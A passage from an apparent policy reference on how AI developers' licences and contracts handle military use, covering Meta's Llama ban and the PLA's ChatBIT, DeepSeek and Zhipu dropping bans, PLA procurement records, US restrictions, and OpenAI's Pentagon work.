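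- **Red lines:** the community should agree on unacceptable uses, and developers could write these into terms of use or special licences.

Gene synthesis companies already check their customers in the way the third proposal describes. For software, the check would work only if approved users could not republish the code. An open-source licence allows them to republish it, so one approved user could make the code available to everyone. Developers who want to check users would have to give up open source, at least in the strict sense, for that material.

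Righetti and Boulanin acknowledge that red lines a community sets for itself may lack a strong enough legal basis to hold violators accountable. They still consider such red lines practically useful, because a developer could blacklist people who break the terms or refuse them updates. These measures could hurt a small company that depends on the project's help, but an army with its own programmers would lose much less, especially if it could download the next update under another name.

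## Meta's Llama: a military ban, Chinese military research and an American exception

Meta published the weights of its Llama language models under a licence that forbids military use. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had built an intelligence tool on one of the models anyway. A few days later, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. The company has since moved on to a new model family, Muse, and keeps the strongest of them to itself.

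### Zuckerberg's pledge of January 2024

In January 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced on Instagram that the company was trying to build general intelligence. He wrote that Meta would "open source it responsibly" and make it widely available "so everyone can benefit", VentureBeat reported. He gave a commercial reason for building it, saying that Meta's planned AI assistants and AIs for creators and businesses would need advances in every area of AI, from reasoning and planning to coding and memory.

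Baker City Herald's *Mark Zuckerberg aims to compete with ChatGPT with latest move* reports that Zuckerberg had no clear definition of general intelligence, though he told The Verge that the ability to reason and intuit seemed central. He also qualified his promise to publish the technology, saying Meta should make it "as widely available as we responsibly can", according to *Zuckerberg’s AGI remarks follow trend of downplaying AI dangers* (l33tdawg, 2024), a repost from Ars Technica. Meta would decide what was responsible, so it could later keep a model closed without breaking his promise.

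Meta also had business reasons for openness. GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* traces the policy to early 2023, when OpenAI's ChatGPT was getting most of the attention. Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known AI researcher, proposed publishing the company's own language model. Meta's lawyers warned that regulators might worry about criminals and foreign adversaries using it, but Zuckerberg sided with LeCun. David Evan Harris, a former research manager at Meta, told GZERO that an open release gets many people "to do free labor for Meta", because outsiders find ways to make the model better and more efficient. A company that publishes for such reasons may stop when the disadvantages outweigh the benefits.

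Wendy Hall, a professor at the University of Southampton who advises the United Nations on AI, called the prospect of open AGI from Meta "really very scary" and said the technology could do a great deal of harm in the wrong hands. Meta's main protection against such misuse was a list of forbidden uses.

### The military term in the Llama licence

Meta wrote its own licence for Llama. The Llama 2 version, dated 18 July 2023, requires users to follow a separate acceptable use policy and to include a copy of the agreement if they pass the model on (Meta, 2023).

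Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* bans activities that present "a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals". The first item on its list of such activities is "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", together with anything covered by US arms export rules.

It is unclear whether the ban covers an army's payroll office. The item names military use without exceptions, but it is in a section about physical danger. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta answers a similar question about critical infrastructure, which is also forbidden. A company that operates critical infrastructure may not use Llama to run it, for example to manage a city's electricity grid, but may use Llama for other work. An army could argue by analogy that payroll is not warfare. The FAQ explains "critical infrastructure" and "disinformation" but not "military".

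Meta also considers exceptions to the ban case by case, and invites government agencies and their partners to contact it if they want to use Llama for a prohibited purpose. An army that uses Llama without asking is unlikely to be discovered, because Meta confirms that it cannot see the inputs or outputs of a downloaded model unless users send them to Meta or publish them.

Meta had trained Llama 2 on human feedback to make it safer. According to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), this training was meant to reduce the risks of crime, hateful or harmful behaviour, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine. The model would therefore probably not have refused a military officer who asked for a summary of a field manual.

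That left enforcement to the courts. "The threat of lawsuit is the enforcement," Harris told GZERO. GZERO thought the threat might deter big competitors such as Google and TikTok but not criminals or hostile states. Stanford CRFM reported that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers explained how they would enforce such policies.

### ChatBIT

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report of 1 November, described a paper that six Chinese researchers had published that June. Two of the six, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked for the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The group also included researchers from the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University.

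The researchers built ChatBIT by adapting Llama 2 13B, a version with 13 billion parameters, using 100,000 records of military dialogue. They intended it to gather and process intelligence and to give officers reliable information for operational decisions. They planned to explore strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions later.

The researchers wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. That figure is hard to interpret because they did not explain how they measured performance, and Reuters could not confirm what the system could do. The researchers also did not say whether any unit had put it into service. The report is good evidence that PLA institutes were experimenting with Llama, but much weaker evidence that the Chinese army gained anything from it.

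Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, doubted that it had. She called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens, or pieces of words, that go into most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because Meta had already done the expensive training on general text, and adapting a finished model takes far less data. EdgeRunner used only sixteen times as many records to adapt OpenAI's small open model. ChatBIT's records may have taught it more about how officers talk than about what they know, so Pineau could well be right that it was a poor system. But a project this small is easy to repeat with a better model and more data.

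Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, which the United States has designated as linked to the PLA, also described using Llama 2 to train jamming strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Another paper described using Llama to process large amounts of police data. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, told Reuters that this was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically trying to use open language models for military purposes.

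### What Meta could do about the breach

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta added that one "outdated" model mattered little compared with China's enormous investment in AI, according to PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models*. Even if true, this argument is awkward for Meta, because a military ban is only worth having if the model would help an army.

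Meta could not recall the researchers' copy of Llama. It could have sued, but it would have needed a court willing and able to enforce an American company's licence against Chinese army institutes. It could have refused to give the researchers its later models, but Amazon, Microsoft, Hugging Face and many other companies also distribute Llama, and a colleague could have downloaded it for them. Reuters knew about ChatBIT because the researchers had published their work.

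William Hannas, lead analyst at CSET, thought nobody could keep China "out of the cookie jar", because the best Chinese and American AI scientists collaborate too much for either side to shut the other out. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, concluded that Meta's ban was hard to enforce. Withholding Llama 2 would have made ChatBIT harder to build in 2024. Withholding it would hinder PLA researchers less today, because they can use strong Chinese open models such as DeepSeek's.

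### Permission for American and allied forces

A few days after the Reuters report, Meta's president of global affairs announced an exception in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024). He wrote that Meta was making Llama available to US government agencies, including those that work on defence, and to their suppliers. He named fourteen partners, including the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin and two younger defence companies, Anduril and Palantir.

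Some of the uses he described were office work. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so technicians could find faults faster, and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data. Scale AI, which prepares data and models for other organisations, was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* identifies this version as Defense Llama, based on Llama 3.

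Meta gave similar access to governments and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*, which cites Bloomberg. Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) announced a further extension to allies in September 2025. It also described Meta's partnership with Anduril to develop wearable devices that give American soldiers "enhanced perception and decision-making capabilities". By then Meta was helping to design military equipment as well as letting others use a published model.

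Meta (2025) also reported in *How Meta Is Supporting US National Security With AI* that Amazon and the data company Snowflake were bringing Llama to the American armed forces on highly sensitive networks. Meta recommended Llama to such customers because they can run it on their own computers and keep "complete control over both the model and their data". The researchers who built ChatBIT had the same control, so Meta could do nothing about them.

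### Which armies the ban still covers

Meta's 2025 acceptable use policy for Llama 4 still prohibits military use and warfare. Meta gave American and allied forces permission to use Llama in a separate decision that is not part of the policy. Gizmodo described this permission as a shift away from Meta's own policy, and in substance it was.

The new rule is, in effect, "no military use without Meta's permission". It bars even armies that are not rivals, such as Brazil's, from using Llama until Meta agrees. Meta no longer objects to the work itself. Scale AI adapted Llama to plan operations and look for an enemy's weaknesses. The Chinese researchers adapted it to analyse intelligence and hoped to move on to strategic planning. These are much the same tasks, but Meta approved of the first project and condemned the second because of the army involved.

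Clegg's justification was that Meta, as an American company that owes much of its success to American values, wants to support the security of the United States and its closest allies. He also argued that China and other countries are developing competing open models, and that one family of open models will probably become a world standard, as Linux and Android did. He thought democracies would be better off if that standard were American. On the risk of misuse, he wrote that countries are responsible for using military AI ethically and in line with international law, and he pointed to a political declaration on the subject that the United States and many allies have signed.

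The argument from competition is a good reason to publish Llama but a poor reason to let armies use it. It also conflicts with the ban on use by the PLA. A model becomes a world standard when people everywhere build on it, including people in China, as happened with Google's Android. As more of them do so, Chinese military engineers can more easily find tools, advice and trained staff.

Fortune (2024) objected to Clegg's use of the phrase "open source" thirteen times in a post about a model that does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. Llama also does not meet the Linux Foundation's definition, which requires information about the training data and the freedom for anyone to reuse and improve the model. If Llama were open source in the strict sense, American agencies would not have needed Meta's permission, and Meta could not have called the PLA's use unauthorised.

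A stronger argument for the exception, which Clegg did not make, is that until November 2024 the ban may have held back American contractors but not the Chinese army. Lockheed Martin has lawyers who check licences and a reputation to protect, while the PLA researchers evidently used Llama despite the ban. Anyone who would rather see the American army ahead therefore has a reason to welcome the change.

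An opponent of all war can reply that if the ban restrained anyone, it restrained the American defence industry, for which Meta lifted it. Meta could have allowed aircraft maintenance and logistics while still refusing operational planning. Clegg did not make that distinction, and he listed Scale AI's work among the "responsible and ethical uses" of Llama.

### Muse Wonder stays closed

In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter about "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people and helps each of them pursue their own goals. He still wanted to share its benefits widely, but he wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. He had attached this condition to his pledge in 2024, and in the letter he gave it more prominence than the pledge itself.

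Meta then reorganised its AI work. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new laboratory, without publishing the weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the model as a first step towards personal superintelligence. In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters that anyone could download (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). In October it launched two more models within three days.

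| Model | Released | Weights | Military use under Meta's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Published | Forbidden |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | Published | Forbidden, with permission for US and allied agencies |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Published | Allowed by the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Not published | Depends on the terms of Meta's hosted service |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Published | Forbidden |

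Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes Muse Wonder and a larger variant as the company's most capable models, available through a hosted service. According to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026), Meta had not said on launch day whether it would publish the weights. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI laboratory, said soon afterwards that the company generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

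Meta has not formally withdrawn its 2024 pledge, and it does not call Muse Wonder a general intelligence. But any AGI Meta built would be its most advanced technology, at least at first. Under the practice Wang described, Meta would keep the AGI closed and release its weights to the public later, if at all.

The practice does not keep Meta far behind other closed developers. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged that Muse Wonder trailed only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and was similar to OpenAI's and Google's models at the time. Because of this change, armies can no longer simply download Meta's best models and must ask Meta, which can sell them or refuse.

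### The terms for Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each piece of text it processes. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company released the model because it wants everyone to have access to advanced models, much the same reason Zuckerberg had given for his pledge. Meta gave the model extra safety training because downloaded copies run without the filters of Meta's own services. It also tested the model for the most severe risks in its safety framework and found that it met the thresholds for release.

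Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that the new licence prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses. Riley mentions no exception for American agencies, but Meta could grant one separately, as it did with Llama.

Lambert calls the licence complex and "unproven in court", and expects many users to ignore it and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. The licence also requires products that use the model to display a "Built with" label, and Lambert writes that almost no one complied when Meta and the Chinese developer of Kimi asked for such labels before. If companies ignore a term that anyone can check by looking at their websites, a military laboratory has little to fear from a ban on military use that Meta has no way to check.

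The model is also easier to hide than its size suggests. Meta and Apple adapted it to run on two Mac Studio desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them, so a laboratory could run it without a data centre or an internet connection.

The Apache licence allows both American and Chinese army units to use Muse Glimmer without asking Meta's permission. Meta's choice of this licence for its smaller model suggests that it no longer considers a military ban essential to every release. EdgeRunner's military assistant has only about 20 billion parameters, though Meta may have thought a 30-billion-parameter model like Muse Glimmer too small to matter.

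Wang told Bloomberg that he expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes this, because he wants the centre of open AI development to remain in the United States. This repeats Clegg's argument about standards and has the same weakness. A Chinese company could adapt the model for civilian customers within the terms of the licence, and the PLA could then copy the adapted version.

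The PLA has less reason to copy Meta's open models than it had in 2024. In Meta's own comparison, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a test of programming in a computer's command line, behind three Chinese open models led by Kimi K3, which scored 85. Meta's model did better than all three at choosing and using software tools, so it might still be worth copying for some military work. But Chinese military researchers no longer depend on an American company for a capable open model.

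## DeepSeek: a military ban that was dropped

DeepSeek, one of the Chinese companies whose models the PLA can use instead of Llama, once banned military use too. The company aims to build AGI and publishes the weights of its models. Its October 2023 licence banned military use "in any way", but in January 2025 it released its best-known model, R1, under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict what the model is used for. Chinese military buyers have since asked for DeepSeek's models by name. American officials say the company also helps the PLA directly, but this is much harder to establish.

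### Liang Wenfeng on AGI and open source

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, previously co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), a May interview with 暗涌Waves, he said that the new company's language models had no direct connection with finance. He described AGI as "probably one of the hardest things we can do next".

Liang's remarks on open release are about competition and reputation more than making money. In a Reuters profile, Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, he argues that OpenAI cannot stop others from catching up by keeping its models closed. He compares open source to a cultural practice and expects it to give a company soft power. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is a translation of a longer interview from July 2024. According to its introduction, quoted in ArnoldIT's *Chinese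 AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024), DeepSeek "has committed to open sourcing all of its models". Goertzel and Clay, by contrast, defend openness as a protection against concentrated power.

In 2024 High-Flyer paid for everything and DeepSeek had no plans to raise money. In May 2026 DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round, worth 50 billion yuan. Liang put in 40% of it himself, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. He still described a route to AGI to the investors, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, based on leaked minutes of the meeting, reports that he thinks the route is through learning. A company funded by its founder can turn customers away more easily than one that owes outside investors a return, though Liang's large share probably leaves him a good deal of freedom.

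### The licence of October 2023

DeepSeek (2023) wrote its own licence for its model weights and used the MIT licence for its code, so the military ban covered the weights but not the programs that run them. DeepSeek says in its licence FAQ that it adapted the text from OpenRAIL, a family of responsible AI licences. It seems to have added the ban deliberately, because the best-known OpenRAIL licence, released with the image generator Stable Diffusion, has no military term. That licence does forbid using the model to predict crimes, a restriction DeepSeek left out.

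The item reads "For military use in any way", which is less open to dispute than Meta's wording. It would cover use by an army's payroll office and presumably by a military hospital.

DeepSeek also defined derived models broadly. They included retrained copies and any new model trained to imitate a DeepSeek model using text that model had generated, a technique called distillation. Users did not have to publish a derived model. If they passed one on, they could choose their own licence, but they had to include the same forbidden uses as an enforceable term.

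DeepSeek would have struggled to enforce these restrictions. It told users that they did not need to apply or register, so it had no list of who held copies. It reserved the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", but it cannot control a copy on someone else's offline computer. The licence also required all disputes to go to court in Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, under Chinese law. If a PLA institute had broken the ban, DeepSeek would have had to sue part of the Chinese military there.

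The FAQ made the ban easy to miss. In it, DeepSeek told developers they could use the models for "any lawful purpose" and summarised the forbidden uses as "illegal or hazardous activities". Most work for an army is lawful, and much of it is not hazardous, so an engineer who read the FAQ but not the attachment to the licence could easily have started a military project in good faith.

### The switch to the MIT licence

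DeepSeek gave up its own licence when it released R1.

| Model | Released | Licence for the weights | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | November 2023 | DeepSeek's own | Forbidden |
| V2 | May 2024 | DeepSeek's own | Forbidden |
| V3 | December 2024 | DeepSeek's own | Forbidden |
| R1 | January 2025 | MIT | Allowed |
| V3-0324, an update of V3 | March 2025 | MIT | Allowed |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | MIT | Allowed |
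| V3.2 | December 2025 | MIT | Allowed |

A defence contractor would break the original V3 licence as soon as it started using the model to build a program for an army that searches captured documents and drafts reports from them. Retraining V3 on military records or using its answers to train a smaller model to imitate it would not avoid the ban, because both results count as derived models. The contractor would also have to include the ban in its sales contract, which would forbid the army to use the program.

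The contractor can do all of this with R1. It must include DeepSeek's copyright notice with any copies it hands over, but it can keep its changes secret and does not have to pay DeepSeek.

DeepSeek explained the change in its Chinese announcement of R1. It wrote that it had introduced its own licence in line with industry practice, but that a non-standard licence could be harder for developers to understand. Stallman and company lawyers make the same complaint about use restrictions. The explanation did not mention military use, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek had changed its mind about the ban or simply wanted a standard licence and dropped the ban as a result. DeepSeek could have kept the ban by adding a short condition to the MIT licence, as Jaeger and Geiger do with their Civil Clause.

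R1 is a derived model, because DeepSeek trained it from the base version of V3. Any other developer who released such a model would have had to include V3's military ban in its terms, but DeepSeek owned V3 and could release R1 on any terms. It had less freedom with two smaller models it published alongside R1, because it built them on Llama and Meta's terms still apply to them.

### Whether the army uses the models

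Reports about DeepSeek and the PLA tend to conflate three claims: that the army uses the models, that the company helps it, and that the company could stop it. The evidence is strongest for the first claim.

In October 2025, The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters review of hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records. The reporters saw a dozen tenders, or invitations to bid, from that year in which PLA bodies indicated that they used or wanted DeepSeek's models. Only one tender referred to Qwen, Alibaba's rival model family. The Jamestown Foundation, whose analyst Sunny Cheung reviewed several hundred tenders, found that notices involving DeepSeek became more frequent during 2025.

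Some of the projects were close to combat. In February 2025 the state-owned arms manufacturer Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour. Reuters reported that DeepSeek powered it, though a language model is unlikely to have steered the vehicle and may have handled planning or spoken orders instead. Beihang University filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms make decisions about small, slow, low-flying targets. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a procurement document for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

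Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take a conventional team of planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the comparison looks doubtful because it gives the human team about 17 seconds per scenario, which is hardly enough to read one. The system would have assessed more than 200 scenarios a second, so ordinary simulation software may have done most of the processing.

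Two committees of the US House of Representatives published more records in a joint report in November 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the procurement notices the committees found.

| Date | What the military wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for an office network, which staff could adapt | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek and Qwen |
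| May 2026 | Models to develop software and AI agents on an internal network | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July 2026 | A training range for cyber operations, including "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek |

Tenders and patents show what buyers wanted and what somebody thought worth protecting, but not whether a product was built or used. Reuters could not establish that all the products existed, and the committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The records could also understate the use, because secret purchases would not appear in public notices. They are still good evidence that many parts of the PLA want DeepSeek's models and that military-linked researchers are building with them. This goes well beyond what Reuters had found about Llama and ChatBIT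 a year earlier, but how much the models help is unknown.

The records, as Reuters and IANS describe them, also mention DeepSeek without specifying a version. A project would have broken the 2023 licence if it was based on the original V3, but not if it was based on R1. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether anyone in the PLA ever violated DeepSeek's ban.

### Whether the company helps the army

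A stronger accusation came in June 2025, when an anonymous senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations (Taipei Times, 2025). The official said this support went beyond open access to DeepSeek's models and included technology services for PLA research institutions. The official also accused DeepSeek of sharing user data with Beijing's surveillance apparatus and of trying to obtain restricted American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia.

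The most specific evidence was the official's statement that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and organisations affiliated with China's defence industry. Reuters could not verify the records. Even if the count is right, it is weak evidence that the company helped, because a buyer can name DeepSeek in a notice without contacting the company. The count is also not comparable with the dozen tenders that Reuters saw, because it is a count of references rather than tenders and includes the defence industry.

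By October 2025 a State Department spokesperson was repeating the accusation in nearly the same words. This made it an official position but added no evidence that outsiders could check. The US government may have secret intelligence that supports the accusation, but it also has an interest in discrediting a strong Chinese competitor, so confident wording alone is not enough to establish the claim.

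*Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a January 2026 letter from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China. Moolenaar wrote that the American chipmaker Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical assistance. Nvidia helped a company improve its models, and an army later used them. Calling this help to the army uses the word loosely, since by that standard any volunteer who fixes a fault in ArduPilot helps every army that flies it. The State Department was alleging something much more direct.

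DeepSeek has not answered the accusation in any of these reports. In June 2025 it did not reply to Reuters's questions about privacy and chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond either. In October it did not reply to a request for comment on military uses of its AI, nor did China's defence ministry respond. DeepSeek's silence is weak evidence for the accusation, because a Chinese company would have good reasons not to discuss the army with foreign journalists even if it had nothing to hide.

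If DeepSeek did work for the PLA, it did not break its own licence, because the 2023 terms bound those who received the model, not its owner. DeepSeek could have sold services to the PLA while forbidding everyone else to do so, much as Meta now decides which militaries may use Llama.

### Whether the company could stop it

DeepSeek can do almost nothing about models it has already published. The PLA's May 2026 notice specified in advance that the models had to work entirely on a military network without internet access. These conditions match those of the isolated laboratory imagined earlier in this reference.

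The company also runs a hosted service, where it could close an army's account if it recognised the customer. It could keep future models private or restore the ban for new releases. But Chinese law requires companies to hand over data when the government asks, according to Taipei Times, and American officials believe that it gives the intelligence services wide access to private companies' computers. DeepSeek might therefore be unable to keep even private models from the PLA.

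For this reason, dropping the ban probably made little difference to the Chinese army. It may have mattered more to a law-abiding contractor in India or Germany, whose lawyers would have rejected V3 and can now approve R1.

Keeping weights private does not fully prevent military use either. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. The review found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek had tried to forbid this use of its own models in its 2023 licence by defining derived models broadly.

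### American restrictions on DeepSeek

The United States has responded mainly by restricting its own use of DeepSeek. A defence law passed in December 2025 bars the company's products from intelligence systems, with exceptions for national security and research, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) extended the restrictions to civilian agencies in an order dated 24 July 2026, which it did not publish until October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains that agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, along with other companies' products built on its models. Agencies can apply for exceptions. DHS cited the risks that users' data would reach the Chinese government and that the software might contain malware or security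 flaws. It did not list the PLA's use of the models as a risk.

China objected to the order, although DeepSeek does not seem to have commented. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the foreign ministry's complaint that Washington was "overstretching the concept of national security". The commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and threatened to respond to any substantive harm. These replies to a purchasing ban do not resolve the allegations about the army.

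A harsher measure would be to put DeepSeek on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without special permission. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a panel of US agencies had approved the listing, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A listing could make it harder for DeepSeek to train its next model, but the PLA would keep the models it already has.

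Governments also have trouble finding out where an open model has gone. In the foreword to the November 2026 report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China warn that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They want a standard that would let buyers identify the model inside a product. Although DHS can give orders to every civilian agency, it still needs suppliers to reveal which models they used. A developer trying to enforce a licence term also depends on this disclosure, but has far less power to obtain it.

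### Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu, another Chinese developer pursuing AGI, dropped a military ban as DeepSeek did. In 2023, it forbade military use in the licence for its language model ChatGLM-6B. In July 2025, it released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence, which allows armies to use the model.

The evidence of contact with the army is more specific for Zhipu than for DeepSeek. The House committees reported that people associated with a cyber intelligence unit of the PLA had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. They concluded with "moderate confidence" that Zhipu and the unit were in regular contact, but did not report what the visitors discussed. Visits are better evidence of a relationship than a product name in a tender, though these could have been sales meetings, inspections or something else.

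Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025. The US Commerce Department said Zhipu's research advanced China's military modernisation, and the company replied that the decision had no factual basis. Its models have since become much more useful for cyber operations. The House foreword cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It adds that users can remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

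Alibaba did not answer when Reuters asked about military use of Qwen. In November 2025 it denied a Financial Times report, based on a White House memo, that it was helping the Chinese military target the United States. This denial was not a ban on military use, and Alibaba has released many Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits such use.

Moonshot published its Kimi K2 model in July 2025 under a modified MIT licence, which requires very large commercial users to display the model's name but does not restrict military use. The company later removed cyberattack material from the training data of a newer model. That might make the newer model less useful to a military hacking unit, but the removal was a measure against misuse in general and did not exclude armies as customers.

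The Chinese government may decide who gets these models. According to the House foreword, the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", but Beijing has reportedly also considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Such a restriction would keep new models from foreign armies but not from the PLA.

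## OpenAI and Anthropic: what a developer can refuse when it keeps the model

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models, so an army that wants to use one has to get access from them. OpenAI began by promising openness and later banned military use, but since February 2026 it has let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic also sold to the Pentagon but refused two uses. The US government then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the two sides are still in court.

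### OpenAI's retreat from openness

OpenAI was founded in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. In its founding announcement, it discussed the prospect of human-level AI, encouraged its researchers to publish their papers and code, and promised to share any patents with the world. In January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email, which OpenAI published eight years later, that it would make sense to be less open as the laboratory got closer to building AI. He took the "open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, which he thought did not require sharing the science.

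OpenAI's 2018 charter predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In 2019 the company held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. It offered GPT-3 only as a hosted service in 2020, and in 2023 it kept even the size and training data of GPT-4 secret, citing competition as well as safety.

Because OpenAI hosted its models, it could now cut off users who broke its rules, which OpenCog and the Thousand Brains Project cannot do.

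### From a military ban to a Pentagon contract

OpenAI's usage policy once listed weapons development and "military and warfare" among prohibited activities with a high risk of physical harm. In January 2024 the company removed "military and warfare" but kept a rule against using its service to develop or use weapons. An army could then use the service for work such as payroll, which the old policy may have prohibited.

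OpenAI said the blanket ban had seemed to exclude work it supported. According to The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office*, the company was helping the Pentagon with cybersecurity at the time. Dozens of people protested at its headquarters, partly over the change, though they were more worried about AGI itself.

OpenAI still took on work close to combat with the remaining rule in place. In December 2024 it agreed to work with the defence company Anduril on systems that protect troops from drones. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025).

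*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of paperwork from these deals, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and all four contracts provided for a two-way exchange of information. Many pages are heavily redacted, but the documents show that the companies went well beyond selling subscriptions and agreed to help adapt their technology to war.

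### What gpt-oss allows

In August 2025, three weeks after the Pentagon's announcement, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, OpenAI trained a copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that the copy stayed below its threshold for high risk. The test did not cover ordinary military use.

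OpenAI released the gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence, with a short usage policy in which it asks users to obey the law. The policy does not repeat the weapons ban that applies to OpenAI's hosted service. A company would therefore have to negotiate with OpenAI to use ChatGPT in a weapon, but could start building one with gpt-oss without negotiating. EdgeRunner needed no further permission to build its military assistant.

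### What "any lawful use" permits

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department (now called the Department of War), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. The term bars suppliers from forbidding any use the law allows. It makes little difference to office work. One source told Axios for *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) that people using AI to make slides faster will not be developing autonomous weapons. The term matters much more on classified networks, where officers plan operations and analyse intelligence.

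A former CIA lawyer argues in *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* that a contract that bars only illegal uses excludes almost nothing. American statutes restrict chemical and biological weapons and occasionally mines, but none of those laws concerns AI. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons mostly governs testing, and the Pentagon can rewrite it at any time. Courts have decided few national security cases, so much of what an army might do with AI is only arguably illegal and would not clearly break the contract. The lawyer's examples include AI that combines commercial databases with drone footage to profile every undocumented immigrant in the country.

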